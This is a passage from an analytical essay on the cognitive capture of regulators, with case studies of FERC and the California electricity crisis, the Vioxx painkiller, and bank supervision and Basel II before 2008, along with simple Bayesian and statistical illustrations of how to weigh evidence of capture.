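*Preventing Economists' Capture* (Zingales, 2014) argues that the pressures on regulators also apply to the academics outside the industry whom they might consult. Zingales writes about his own profession, economics. Many economists need data that only companies hold, and companies prefer to share it with researchers who have treated their sources kindly. Consulting and expert-witness work pays better on the side with more money. Journal editors have great power over young authors, so if a few editors favor one view, authors may start to favor it before they submit anything.

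In one of his examples, a payday lender offered a colleague of his the chance to run a field study after she had written favourably about payday loans. The company had no say over her conclusions, but an embarrassing result would have put future access to that lender, and to others like it, in doubt. Even if nobody behaves improperly, the studies that get done will tend to be favourable to payday lenders.

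In Chicago Booth's *Preventing Economists' Capture*, a shorter version of the essay, Zingales illustrates the effect of selective reporting with a coin flip. If researchers can report a flip only when it lands tails, readers who know the total number of flips can work out how many landed heads, but other readers will see only tails in the published papers and may take this for an established fact. An official who reads the research conscientiously would be misled in the same way.

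Zingales tested for bias in research on executive pay. He took the 150 papers on the subject that readers had downloaded most from a large online repository before 2008, dropped a few surveys, and sorted the others by their abstracts. About 15% found that chief executives' pay was justified or too low, 21% found it too high, and the rest were neutral. The leading economics journals published a disproportionate share of the papers that defended pay levels, and these papers were cited more than others with the same number of downloads. This evidence is suggestive at best. Finance journals and law reviews showed no significant tilt, Zingales did the sorting himself, and only about 22 papers defended pay levels, so reclassifying a handful might change the result.

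Zingales also looked at a panel of senior economists at elite American universities. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the others to disagree that the typical chief executive is paid more than he or she contributes to the firm. He acknowledges that boards may invite economists who already think well of chief executives, rather than change their minds. Either way, an official who seeks advice from the economists with the most experience of business is more likely to hear the view that businesses prefer.

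The argument also applies to experts who are not motivated by money. Zingales imagines an economist who wants only fame and influence and knows two ways to deal with banks that are too big to fail. One solves the problem fully at great cost to the banks, and the other solves part of it at little cost to them. If she proposes the full solution, people will call her unrealistic and stop inviting her to conferences. If she proposes the partial one, she may see it enacted and get the credit, and when it fails years later everyone will blame the politicians. An expert community with nothing to sell could create the same incentive, since it too can offer conference invitations, citations and a hearing in government to people whose views it considers respectable.

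### Why twenty advisers may count as two

An official who suspects one adviser of bias will naturally consult others. The US Treasury had plenty of advice during the financial crisis, but according to Zingales, one of its officials recalled that every call from Manhattan's 212 area code carried the same message, to "buy the toxic assets". Twenty such calls feel like strong confirmation, but their value as evidence depends on whether the callers formed their opinions independently.

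A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose that *n* advisers each estimate some quantity, such as the yearly number of accidents a technology will cause. Their estimates are equally reliable, with the same variance σ², and the correlation between the errors of any two advisers is ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

If the advisers were fully independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent advisers whose average would be just as accurate:

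effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With twenty advisers and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent opinions is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. With ρ = 0.1, it is 20/2.9, or about 6.9. As the number of advisers grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 an agency that consulted the entire profession would get the equivalent of at most two independent opinions.

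Doubling the panel from twenty to forty at ρ = 0.5 raises the effective number only from 1.90 to 1.95. Adding one equally reliable adviser to the original twenty, with errors unrelated to theirs, raises it to 2.9, but only if the agency gives that adviser about a third of the total weight. If all twenty-one have an equal vote, the effective number is 2.1, and most of the gain is lost.

The values of ρ here are invented, and real advice rarely takes the form of a single number. Advisers may also agree because the evidence is good, in which case their agreement is no cause for suspicion. But the calculation also understates the possible error, because it assumes that errors cancel out on average. If everyone trained in a field learned the same mistake, their estimates will all be off in the same direction, and adding more estimates will not correct it. Chicago Booth quotes an official at the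 European Central Bank who knew that the market participants he spoke to had an interest in a Greek bailout. He tried every day to undo the bias in what they told him, and said that whether he fully succeeded "remains an open question".

### Models and measures that carry assumptions

Expert views also enter an agency through its tools. A model or an index rests on assumptions, and once a rule requires officials to use it, they apply those assumptions whether or not they know of them. One paper that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two American mortgage-finance companies, commissioned from well-known economists estimated the chance of a shock as severe as the one in their capital standard at less than one in 500,000. Chicago Booth cites this as an example of a serious mistake. The estimate was "based on historical data", so it assumed that the housing market would continue to behave as it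 had in the past. A reader who remembers the number but forgets that qualification accepts the assumption without considering it.

Competition regulators commonly use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index to judge whether a few sellers dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of each seller's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten sellers of equal size score 1,000, which suggests healthy competition. The index assumes that a buyer who dislikes one seller's price can turn to another.

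That assumption can fail for electricity. Suppose ten companies each own a power plant that can supply 100 megawatts. When customers need 700 megawatts, the grid can do without any one company, so none can overcharge. On a hot afternoon when customers need 950, any nine companies can supply only 900, so all ten are needed and each can ask almost any price. The HHI is 1,000 in both cases. Electricity customers in the 1990s could not see the current price, so they did not cut back when it rose, and the grid operator had to buy whatever power was needed to prevent a blackout.

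### California's electricity market, 1998–2001

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets in the United States, relied on a test built around the HHI when California opened its new market in 1998. Prices there rose steeply from April 2000. One group of economists later attributed at least 59% of that summer's price increases to market power, which sellers exercised by withholding electricity they could have supplied. FERC insisted until early 2001 that the main cause was a genuine shortage.

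Rilinger (2023), in *Who captures whom?*, went through three archives, interviewed 36 officials and found little support for material capture. Most other writers on the episode blame Enron and the other companies that sold the power. Enron had recommended several of FERC's chairs for the post and had easy access to the commissioners, but investigators found no favours given in exchange for decisions, and FERC repeatedly imposed price caps that the sellers opposed.

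The sellers did try to control what the commissioners heard. They argued that prices reflected a shortage, and in early 2001, when FERC required them to justify any price above a certain level, they sent it thousands of pages of transaction records every day, which its staff did not even try to read. This looks like Wagner's information capture, but a lack of information was not the whole explanation. If the commissioners had faced only what Rilinger calls an information problem, they would have recognised what was wrong as soon as somebody showed them the evidence. In August and October 1998, California's own market monitors had sent FERC reports that traced sudden price spikes to market power, with the data attached. The commissioners considered the reports and decided that the companies met FERC's standard.

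Rilinger concludes that the regulators had a worldview problem, meaning that they received the right information but did not understand what it meant. They pictured the electricity market as a place where separate buyers and sellers strike deals and the grid operator merely carries them out. He traces this picture to a legal doctrine called the contract path, which treats electricity as if it travelled along a line from seller to buyer, when it actually spreads across the whole grid. The utilities, which generated power and delivered it to homes, invented the contract path in the 1960s for their own accounts. In the 1980s they lobbied FERC to adopt it because it gave them an advantage over independent producers who needed to use their lines. FERC's staff knew that it was a "convenient fiction", as they wrote in 1993, but it was simple to administer and caused few disputes at the time.

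By the late 1990s the doctrine had been part of FERC's reasoning for more than a decade. Most commissioners and their staff were lawyers who had learned it as settled law. Only about ten people in the agency's economics office worked on electricity. In 1999 two of the office's economists published an article explaining that even small producers could gain market power when transmission lines were congested, but the commissioners did not take up this view.

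The case strongly supports two parts of the four-part test. Alternatives went untested, and decisions went against FERC's mandate, since the law required it to ensure "just and reasonable" prices. The evidence for where the frame came from is weaker. FERC had adapted its own test from federal antitrust agencies' merger guidelines, and one of California's monitors recalled that the commissioners could not see why a measure that worked in every other market should fail for electricity. The commissioners may have learned to think of markets this way from antitrust practice, and the contract path doctrine may only have made it easier to ignore the engineers. Rilinger has good evidence that the utilities brought the doctrine to FERC, but he partly infers that it led to the commissioners' blindness in 2000.

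His distinction between the two kinds of problem is still useful because they develop at different speeds. A company can hide or bury information within months, and that company is usually the one that profits. A worldview gets into doctrine, training and routine over many years, and the market may have changed by the time it matters. California's reforms turned the utilities from sellers of electricity into buyers, and the high prices that FERC failed to recognise as a sign of market power drove some of them into bankruptcy. An investigator who followed Stigler's advice and asked who had gained would have identified Enron and the other power traders, which entered the business long after FERC had adopted the idea.

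## How cognitive capture can be detected

When FERC blamed a shortage for California's high electricity prices, it agreed with the companies that sold the power. The commissioners may have lost their independent judgment, or they may have studied the market and found the sellers' argument convincing. To tell which, an investigator needs to know how officials reached the decision, but most of the evidence that critics cite concerns only what they decided.

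In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that several generations of researchers have found correlations between agencies' decisions and industry's wishes, but few have shown that these amount to capture. An industry and the public sometimes want the same thing, and officials may have good reasons to treat some firms differently. Scheffler, in *Failure to Capture*, finds that the academic literature gives little guidance on how far businesses get what they want from American rule-making.

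### How a neutral regulator can seem to favour large firms

Several researchers have found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs from large, experienced companies faster than drugs from small ones. By Stigler's reasoning, the large companies must have captured the agency. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) uses a mathematical model to test whether the same pattern could arise at an agency that favors no company.

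The regulator in the model has to choose when to stop reviewing a drug and approve it. Approving early satisfies patients who want the drug, while waiting brings in more trial results. The regulator treats approval as irreversible, because recalling a harmful drug would not repair the damage to its reputation. It starts with a rough estimate of the drug's danger and updates the estimate as results arrive. If *s* is the variance of the first estimate, σ² is the noise in the trial results and *t* is the length of the review so far, the remaining uncertainty is

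S(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/σ²).

The regulator approves the drug once its estimated danger falls below a threshold. The threshold is stricter while S(*t*) is large, because the regulator can still learn a lot by waiting.

Some companies make safer drugs than others, and the regulator learns about a company from each drug it submits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *s* is 2 for a newcomer's drug but only 1.1 for a familiar company's drug, and that σ² is 1. After one unit of review time, the uncertainty about the familiar company's drug falls to about 0.52. The newcomer's drug needs 1.41 units to reach the same point, or 41% more. Carpenter proves that familiar companies can generally expect quicker approval for the drugs that get approved. Within limits, this is true even of a company with a worse safety record than average, because the regulator is more certain about how safe its drugs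 are.

Companies that enter a market early have another advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients press the regulator for a drug only while they have no treatment. If 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug cures half of those still ill, the first drug would cure 50,000 people, the second 25,000 and the third 12,500, so the regulator has less reason to hurry each time. Even a second drug that cured 60% of the remaining patients would help only 30,000 people, so an equally safe and more effective drug could wait longer than the first one did. Large companies tend to submit more drugs and enter new markets sooner, so they benefit on both counts.

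The model proves that the pattern can arise without capture, but not that it did at the FDA. Carpenter assumes, for example, that the regulator has a perfect memory, whereas real officials leave and take their knowledge of companies with them. He also finds that if large companies have political influence, it increases the advantage of entering early, so both causes may operate together.

The familiarity result makes cognitive capture particularly hard to detect. Carpenter's regulator favours companies it knows only because it has learned something useful about them, while in Kwak's account familiarity matters as a social tie. To separate the two explanations, an investigator could compare companies with equally long records at the agency and see whether those with closer personal ties to officials still did better.

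### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes's rule is a formula for how much new evidence should change an opinion. When the question is whether an agency has been captured, the size of the change depends on how likely the evidence would be if the agency were captured, compared with how likely it would be otherwise.

An agency's agreement with the industry can be weak evidence of capture, because industries are often right or at least persuasive, and independent agencies may agree with them too. If 20 of 100 agencies are captured, an investigator who knows nothing else about an agency should put the chance of capture at 20%. If captured agencies adopt the industry's position 90% of the time and independent ones do so 60% of the time, then 18 captured agencies and 48 independent ones adopt it. Learning that an agency sided with the industry therefore raises the probability of capture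 only from 20% to about 27% (18 of 66).

Suppose that 20 of 100 agencies are captured, and that officials dismiss contrary evidence without testing it at 60% of captured agencies but only 10% of independent ones. That makes 12 captured agencies and 8 independent ones, so when an investigator finds this behavior at an agency, the probability that the agency is captured rises from 20% to 60%. These figures are invented, but similar figures would lead to the same conclusion. Agreement with industry is weak evidence of capture because independent agencies also agree with industry often.

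In the same figures, only 2 of the captured agencies reject the industry's position, compared with 32 of the independent ones, so a rejection lowers the probability of capture to about 6%. Knowing only that officials did not dismiss the contrary evidence lowers it to 10%.

One decision in the industry's favour is weak evidence of capture, and a long run of them is weaker evidence than it seems, because the decisions are rarely independent. If they were, five in a row would raise the probability of capture from 20% to about 65%. But an agency that had a good reason to agree with the industry the first time probably has the same reason the fifth time. Similarly, twenty advisers who trained together may provide only as many independent opinions as two who did not.

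The conclusion also depends on the investigator's initial estimate of the probability of capture, and nobody knows how common capture is. An investigator who started at 5% would reach only 24% after learning that officials had dismissed contrary evidence, while one who started at 50% would reach 86%. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the agency was captured. Their estimates would converge only after several independent pieces of strong evidence, such as officials holding unwelcome studies to a stricter standard or repeating a company's claims as fact.

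### Three routes to capture in the Vioxx case

Vioxx was a painkiller that the American company Merck sold mainly to people with arthritis. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after one of its own trials showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Vioxx may have caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks in the United States alone. About 400,000 people had taken it in the UK, where politicians and the editor of *The Lancet* blamed the regulator's closeness to drug companies.

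Heims and Moxon (2024), in *Mechanisms of regulatory capture*, examined how the British regulator, the Medicines Control Agency, made its decisions. They used process tracing, in which researchers break a proposed cause into steps and look for the evidence that each step should have left. They read 1,680 press articles, 68 documents from the regulators and their scientific committees, 42 from other government bodies, and 59 from sources such as court cases, inquiries and medical journals. They read the material in chronological order so that knowing the outcome would not bias their interpretation. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, they did not require proof that the company intended to capture anyone, because cultural capture can happen without intent.

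Researchers tested three routes to capture. For each, they wanted evidence of every step, including a final decision that served the company at the public's expense.

| Route | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving door | An official stands to gain personally by helping the company | The official takes part in the decision and argues the company's case | The official shifts the final decision |
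| Information overload | Officials reach the limit of what they can process | They neglect other sources for lack of time | The decision rests overwhelmingly on the company's information |
| Cultural capture | Officials who share the company's outlook do not question what it tells them | They ignore or dismiss outside evidence | The decision rests overwhelmingly on the company's information and opinions |

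Heims and Moxon asked how likely each trace was to appear if the suspected route to capture was operating, which they call certainty, and how few other explanations there were for it, which they call uniqueness. These correspond roughly to the two probabilities in Bayes's rule. For instance, a huge volume of company data has high certainty as a sign of information overload but low uniqueness, because the company may be following submission rules.

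The evidence for the revolving door centred on Professor Langman, an expert on painkillers who had sat on the Committee on Safety of Medicines since 1987. Merck had hired him as a consultant and was funding a British trial of Vioxx that he led. He left the room when the committee discussed licensing the drug in 1999. In December 2001 the chair asked him to stay for a discussion of new safety concerns, though he took no part in the decision. At that meeting the committee recommended stronger warnings on the label, and Heims and Moxon found no sign that he had changed anyone's mind. But they had no full transcripts or records of private conversations, so they could not rule out his influence.

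Researchers found little evidence that the agency was overloaded with information. Merck's British arm supplied 270 volumes of studies with its application, but the agency's staff assessed them competently and asked for more data on side effects. Once the drug was on sale, officials also used independent studies and doctors' reports of suspected reactions.

Cultural capture is the closest of the three to cognitive capture, and the evidence for it was more mixed. In 2000 a Merck trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did no harm. It also argued that observational studies, which follow patients in ordinary care, were too weak to show otherwise. The regulators likewise ranked randomised trials above observational studies and waited for more trial data. They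 also trusted the studies Merck supplied and did not consider that it might be withholding data. But they accepted that Merck might be wrong about naproxen, and they based the label warnings they introduced in 2002 largely on independent studies.

Heims and Moxon conclude that capture was limited and that the regulators' slowness had more to do with real scientific uncertainty and a standard of evidence that most medical researchers share. Heart attacks were already common in the age group that took Vioxx, and many studies compared it with painkillers that later turned out to carry similar risks. The label warnings strongly support this conclusion, since a captured regulator would seldom act on outside studies against a company's commercial interest.

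One of their findings fits the conclusion less well. The regulators questioned observational studies that supported Merck's theory about naproxen less vigorously than those that found a danger in Vioxx. A preference for randomised trials cannot explain this, because it should count equally against all observational studies. Heims and Moxon also claim a very high degree of confidence in their analysis of cultural capture. That seems too high for a study of documents, because cultural capture, in Kwak's account, works through unstated understandings, and minutes record only the reasons officials chose to give.

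The case still does not meet the four-part test. The preference for randomised trials came from medical research in general, and nobody has traced it to Merck. One could argue that the medical profession had captured the regulator, to Merck's benefit, since companies run most of the trials. But officials examined the observational studies and acted on some of them, so they had tested the alternative. Other researchers who have studied British drug regulation see a bias toward industry, and a single case cannot settle that dispute.

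### Who calls a decision captured

Many investigations begin with an accusation. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) studied who makes such accusations. Yackee gave the same definition of capture to interest groups that had taken part in making 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents, and asked whether they would call the process captured.

Groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether the agency was captured, and those that got less of what they wanted were more likely to say it was. Yackee had predicted this from research on self-serving bias, people's tendency to explain their failures in ways that protect their self-image. The results also raise the possibility that some groups use the label deliberately to discredit a rule they dislike.

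Because Yackee compared groups that went through the same process, differences between rules cannot explain the disagreement. But the results do not show that the losers were wrong. If an industry really had captured a rule, its opponents would lose and would be right to complain, while the winners would have good reason to deny it. An accusation from a losing group is therefore weak evidence, since the group would probably make it whether or not capture had occurred. A winner's denial is also weak evidence. An accusation from a group that got what it wanted would be much stronger evidence. Yackee's study is also limited because it covers a single agency and measures opinions about capture, which may differ from capture itself.

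### What each kind of source can settle

*Documents* can contribute to all four parts of the test. Dated emails, drafts and speeches are the best evidence of where a frame came from, because they show what officials thought before and after they met the group. Li's study of digital trade relied on such emails. Documents can also show whether officials answered an objection or merely noted it. They are much less useful for identifying alternatives that nobody raised, because the minutes don't record them.

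*Interviews* can help with those, since a former official may remember an idea that colleagues considered too naive to write down. They can also reveal informal contacts, but they are a poor guide to why an official holds a belief, because people influenced by status or friendship often do not know it. People who lost an argument inside an agency may judge it as Yackee's losing groups did, so an investigator should also interview those who won.

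*Surveys* can show how widely officials share a view or identify with an outside group, as the survey of Dutch supervisors did, but not whether this changes their decisions. A single survey also cannot show whether officials held a view before they met the group. To find that out, researchers would have to question the same people when they joined the agency and again some years later.

Staffing data, calendars and meeting records are evidence of a route by which outside views could enter an agency, but of very little else. A scientist who moved from a company to a regulator has had the opportunity to spread the company's view there, but may never have done so. Heims and Moxon report that the few good studies of the revolving door found minimal evidence of excessive influence.

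None of these sources is enough on its own to show whether a decision went against the mandate. That also requires interpreting the law and judging what the agency would otherwise have done. In an essay on ProMarket, Daniel Carpenter proposes using the intent of the statute as a benchmark for the public interest, because legislators have at least voted on it. He accepts that agencies also depart from their statutes for reasons unrelated to industry. He suggests that an executive order could set criteria for a capture "index", but he struggles to say who should apply it. Courts are badly suited to this, agencies' inspectors general are busy, and universities depend on money from both government and companies. An index would also tend to give the most weight to whatever is easiest to count, such as meetings and job moves, which is mostly the weaker evidence.

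Internal emails occasionally reveal how officials think about the people they regulate. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) discusses emails from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of the bank Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment. James Kidney, a lawyer at the agency, wanted to pursue senior executives and warned colleagues that they might "adopt the thinking of those sponsoring these structures". Reid Muoio, who led the team, sympathetically described the kind of people such cases involve as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney lost the argument, so his warning alone would be weak evidence of capture. Muoio's email is stronger evidence because he was on the winning side and wrote it at the time. But it doesn't show that his sympathy came from Goldman or decided the outcome, and Kwak allows that the agency might have lost the broader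 case in court.

### Precautions without proof

Kwak offers the emails as a rare exception. In the same post he writes that he will "completely concede the identification problem", the difficulty of isolating one cause among many. Regulatory decisions usually have more than enough causes to explain them, and nobody collects data on how many officials' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

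Kwak had already answered this objection in his work on the financial crisis. If governments guard only against what they can prove, he argues, they will protect regulation from bribery but leave it open to every other kind of influence. He accepts that the existing rules might be the best available, but thinks a government should reach that conclusion deliberately and "not by default".

The reply is persuasive for precautions that impose little burden. Suppose that capture would do the public 100 units of harm and that a precaution would prevent half of it. At a 27% probability of capture, the precaution is worth having if its burden is less than 13.5 units, even though 27% is far from proof. Requiring officials to record why they rejected contrary evidence might well be a small enough burden, and it would also give later investigators better evidence. But a 27% probability cannot justify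 publicly accusing an agency of capture, and Heims and Moxon warn that unwarranted accusations erode trust in regulators whose advice the public may need.

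## Finance before the 2008 crisis

Cognitive capture became a familiar charge because of the officials who supervised banks before the 2008 crisis. Some critics made the charge while the banks were still thriving. Griffith-Jones and Persaud (2003), in *The Political Economy of Basle II and Implications for Emerging Economies*, suspected "a capture of minds". Bankers know more about banking than their regulators do and can pay outside experts to write studies, so they often persuade even conscientious regulators. Buiter made his remark about osmosis five years later.

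By 2008, American house prices were falling and borrowers were defaulting. Banks around the world had used short-term loans to buy securities built from American mortgages. When the securities lost value, many banks had too little capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses), and governments had to rescue them. Critics asked whether supervisors had allowed banks to get into this position because they had come to think like bankers.

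### What supervisors believed

Adair Turner, who became chair of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) in 2008, described the agency's earlier outlook in *The Turner Review* (March 2009). The FSA had believed that markets mostly correct themselves and discipline banks better than supervisors can, and that a bank's managers and directors were better placed than any regulator to judge its risks. Its supervisors therefore checked that a bank had proper systems and procedures but seldom challenged its strategy. When a bank proposed someone to manage its risks, supervisors checked the candidate for past dishonesty and left the bank to judge the person's technical skill.

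This outlook drew on the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information. If that is true, the price of a mortgage security is the best available guide to its risk, and more trading should make the financial system safer. Turner told Prospect, a British magazine, in 2009 that the theory had been "in the DNA" of financial regulators worldwide. The FSA had assumed that it could intervene only after identifying a specific market failure, and it did not consider out-of-control management at a bank sufficient reason. The theory thus served as a frame that determined which facts could justify action.

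### How the belief entered the rules

The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank capital. In the years before the crisis, its members were central banks and supervisors from 13 rich countries. Its first accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Mortgages had half the weight of business loans, however risky the individual loans were, so a bank needed $4 million of capital for $100 million of mortgages and $8 million for $100 million of business loans.

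In 1996 the Basel Committee let banks use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they needed for assets they held to trade. Its second accord, Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended this approach to ordinary loans. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula converted the estimates into a capital requirement. A bank gained from making low estimates because they let it hold more loans with the same capital. For example, if a bank's estimates reduced the risk weight on its mortgages from 50% to 15%, the capital required for $100 million of mortgages would fall from $4 million to $1.2 million, and the original $4 million could support about $333 million of mortgages.

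In the same year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the major investment banks use their own models to calculate their required capital. Kwak writes that this gave the banks more room to borrow, though how much it increased their borrowing is disputed. Kwak adds that the SEC received new oversight powers in exchange but hardly used them. This suggests that the SEC trusted the models, though a shortage of skilled staff could also explain it.

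The Federal Reserve declined to examine whether nonbank mortgage lenders whose parent companies also owned banks were complying with consumer protection law. This decision did not involve models. According to Kwak, the dominant theory was that competition would protect consumers best, and no federal financial regulator had consumer protection as its main task. He thinks the decision is especially hard to defend because a 1994 law against abusive home loans applied to mortgages based on their terms, regardless of who made them.

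Basel II came too late to have caused much of the crisis directly. European banks began to apply it only in 2007, and American banks later still. Many of the worst losses were on assets that banks held to trade, and as the FSA points out, Basel II barely changed the rules for those. The models that regulators had accepted in 1996 therefore probably did more direct harm. In Britain, Basel II did harm partly by occupying many skilled staff at the FSA and the banks while trading risks grew and banks became more likely to run out of cash.

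### Warnings about the models

In May 2001 seven academics answered the Basel Committee's request for comments with *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001). They welcomed the aim of matching capital more closely to risk but objected to value at risk, the measure on which banks' models relied. A bank's one-day 99% value at risk is the loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred.

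The measure gives no indication of how bad that one day could be. If the value at risk is $1 million, the largest possible loss might be $1.1 million or $100 million. The measure can also mislead a bank that adds up the figures for separate investments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two unrelated loans has a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing. Each loan alone has a 99% value at risk of zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. But the chance that at least one of them fails is

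1 − 0.992² ≈ 1.6%,

so the value at risk of the two together is $100 million. Adding the separate figures would give zero.

Daníelsson and colleagues ended their introduction with the plea "Reconsider before it is too late." Their most important objection was that the models treated market risk as independent of what banks do, like the weather. But if prices fall and similar models lead every bank to sell at once, the sales push prices down further. In October 1998, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days when many traders who had made the same bet on it tried to get out together. Rules that encouraged all banks to use similar models could therefore cause crashes that would not otherwise have happened.

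The Basel Committee kept the internal models. Griffith-Jones and Persaud then proposed a test for cognitive capture: compare what a rule controls with the market failures that justify it. Bank rules should be strictest for the largest banks, whose collapse does the most damage, and should restrain lending in a boom. Basel II did almost the reverse, because it set lower capital requirements for banks with sophisticated models, which were mostly the large ones, and its requirements tended to fall in good times.

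This test has the same weakness as Stigler's method, because it infers influence from who gains. It also works only if the investigator has identified the market failures correctly. Griffith-Jones and Persaud admitted that nobody might ever know whether the banks had captured the committee. But they made their diagnosis before the crisis, so it did not depend on hindsight.

Some objections did succeed. German officials and bankers feared that Basel II would make loans to small firms too expensive. After intense lobbying, the committee reduced the capital requirement for loans to companies with annual sales below €50 million by about 10% on average. The argument was that small firms are less likely than large ones to default at the same time. Griffith-Jones and Persaud had statistical evidence that banks could similarly reduce their risk by lending to both rich and developing countries, but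 the draft made no allowance for this. Bargaining power explains the difference better than cognitive capture does, because Germany had a seat on the committee and developing countries did not.

### Other objections that regulators set aside

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, wanted federal law to override, or preempt, more of the state laws that applied to those banks. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over the late fees on her credit card. During the case, the OCC proposed a regulation that classified late fees as interest, which meant that the fees were subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley and 15 supported the bank. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC and ruled for Citibank.

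In 2003 the OCC proposed two broader preemption rules and received more than 2,700 comment letters. Kwak reports that, excluding form letters, most of the letters opposed the rules. This was true in every category of respondent except a residual group from the banking industry. The OCC changed some details but kept its position on the main issue.

An agency may be right to go against most of the comment letters it receives, especially on a point of law. A court had already supported the OCC's reading in Smiley's case, and a single national rule may well lower the cost of credit. But the letters showed the OCC that informed people disputed its view. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2005 that the OCC could have consulted more and documented its decision better. Without fuller documents, it is hard to tell whether officials weighed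 the objections.

In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. Donald Kohn of the Federal Reserve and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers criticised him strongly, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy. The economist Robert Shiller was also publishing research showing that housing bubbles could occur. Supervisors almost certainly knew that prominent economists disagreed with them.

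### What official reviews found

The IMF does not regulate banks, but it monitors the economies of its member countries and is supposed to warn them of danger. In April 2006 it reported that spreading credit risk from banks to a wider range of investors had made the financial system more resilient. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the IMF had failed to give clear warning. It found that staff had expected market discipline and self-regulation to prevent serious trouble at financial institutions, and had thought crises unlikely in advanced economies.

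The evaluators attributed this mainly to groupthink among economists with similar training, but they also suggested "intellectual capture" by the governments and central banks of advanced economies, whose reputation and expertise sometimes left IMF staff in awe. Private banks influenced the IMF at most indirectly. If American and British officials had adopted the banks' view, the IMF then adopted it from the officials, so its approval gave them little new information.

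According to the evaluators, IMF staff had ignored or misread plentiful figures on credit growth and borrowing, and missing data was not a core problem. In April 2008, the IMF published an estimate of the financial sector's losses without access to any additional data. The staff's handling of data resembles the worldview problem that Rilinger found at FERC.

But some IMF staff may have understood the danger and said nothing. Several senior staff members told the evaluators that strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. An economist who keeps quiet to protect her career has not adopted the view she leaves unchallenged, so the IMF's silence is not good evidence of what all its staff believed.

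In 2009, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, commissioned an outside review led by a finance professor, David Beim. Beim (2014) told the Senate that Dudley had asked him to study systemic risk, the danger that trouble at some banks will bring down the whole system. A footnote in his report quoted a New York Fed supervisor as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation but gave no reason, and he refused.

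The remark is valuable because it came from inside the institution, but it is the opinion of one unnamed employee and does not identify a decision that capture affected. The officers' request adds little, since a false accusation may also embarrass people.

Turner's remark about "cognitive capture" dates from 2010, but he had given Prospect a broader account in 2009, distinguishing open lobbying from capture "through the intellectual zeitgeist". When an industry is very successful, he said, people assume that what it says must be sensible. Investment banks also employ many good economists, none of whom is likely to write a paper arguing that the financial sector has grown too large. Turner had not run the FSA during the boom, so he had less reason than his predecessors to defend its record. But he was speaking after the crisis, when it is easy to overestimate how many people had held the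 discredited view.

### Other explanations

Banks had many ways to get what they wanted without changing anyone's mind. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised, seems to have attracted them by promising lax regulation. It even let the lender IndyMac backdate new capital to make its finances look stronger. In the late 1990s, the US derivatives regulator proposed rules that were not adopted. In *Adair Turner*, a later interview in Prospect, Turner blames the lobbying power of large financial firms. Lall (2009), in *Why Basel II failed and why any Basel III is doomed*, also attributes Basel II's failure to regulatory capture, and emphasises the timing and sequence of rule-making. Material capture alone probably explains the Office of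 Thrift Supervision's conduct, but it does not explain the views of the IMF's staff, who took no fees from banks and still largely agreed with the banks' supervisors.

Supervisors may have regulated lightly because elected governments wanted them to, whatever they privately thought. Turner told Prospect that ministers "right at the top" had made speeches aimed at the FSA in favour of light-touch regulation. London's financial sector provided jobs and a great deal of tax revenue, and the FSA had to take the sector's competitiveness into account. American presidents had appointed officials who already favoured deregulation. But Turner thought politicians had themselves absorbed assumptions about the benefits of the financial sector, so some of the capture may have occurred among ministers before it reached the regulator.

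One explanation is that supervisors made an honest error by reasonably deferring to the best opinion of the time. Most economists had missed the danger. The IMF's evaluators found that the standard models of the whole economy included money and asset markets only in rudimentary form. The IMF's chief economist admitted in April 2009 that until recently he had thought banking and lending mattered relatively little to economic fluctuations. Years of calm seemed to confirm this view. Turner called the result "a sort of 50-year long giant intellectual mistake", which the FSA had inherited.

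This explanation probably accounts for more than the others, but it does not fully excuse the supervisors. Daníelsson and colleagues were also experts, and they had identified faults in particular rules. The expert consensus may also have been influenced by the industry, for the reasons Zingales gives about data, consulting work and careers. A supervisor who followed academic opinion in good faith could still have adopted a view that banks had helped to form.

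The crisis may have been bad luck, since the fact that it happened does not show that it was likely. It also struck countries with very different kinds of supervision. In the United States, more than 30 OCC employees worked on site at a bank the size of Citibank, while Britain had no permanent on-site staff at its banks, and both systems failed. Canada, which had few supervisors per bank, came through well. These differences are a good reason to doubt that supervisors' closeness to banks caused the crisis.

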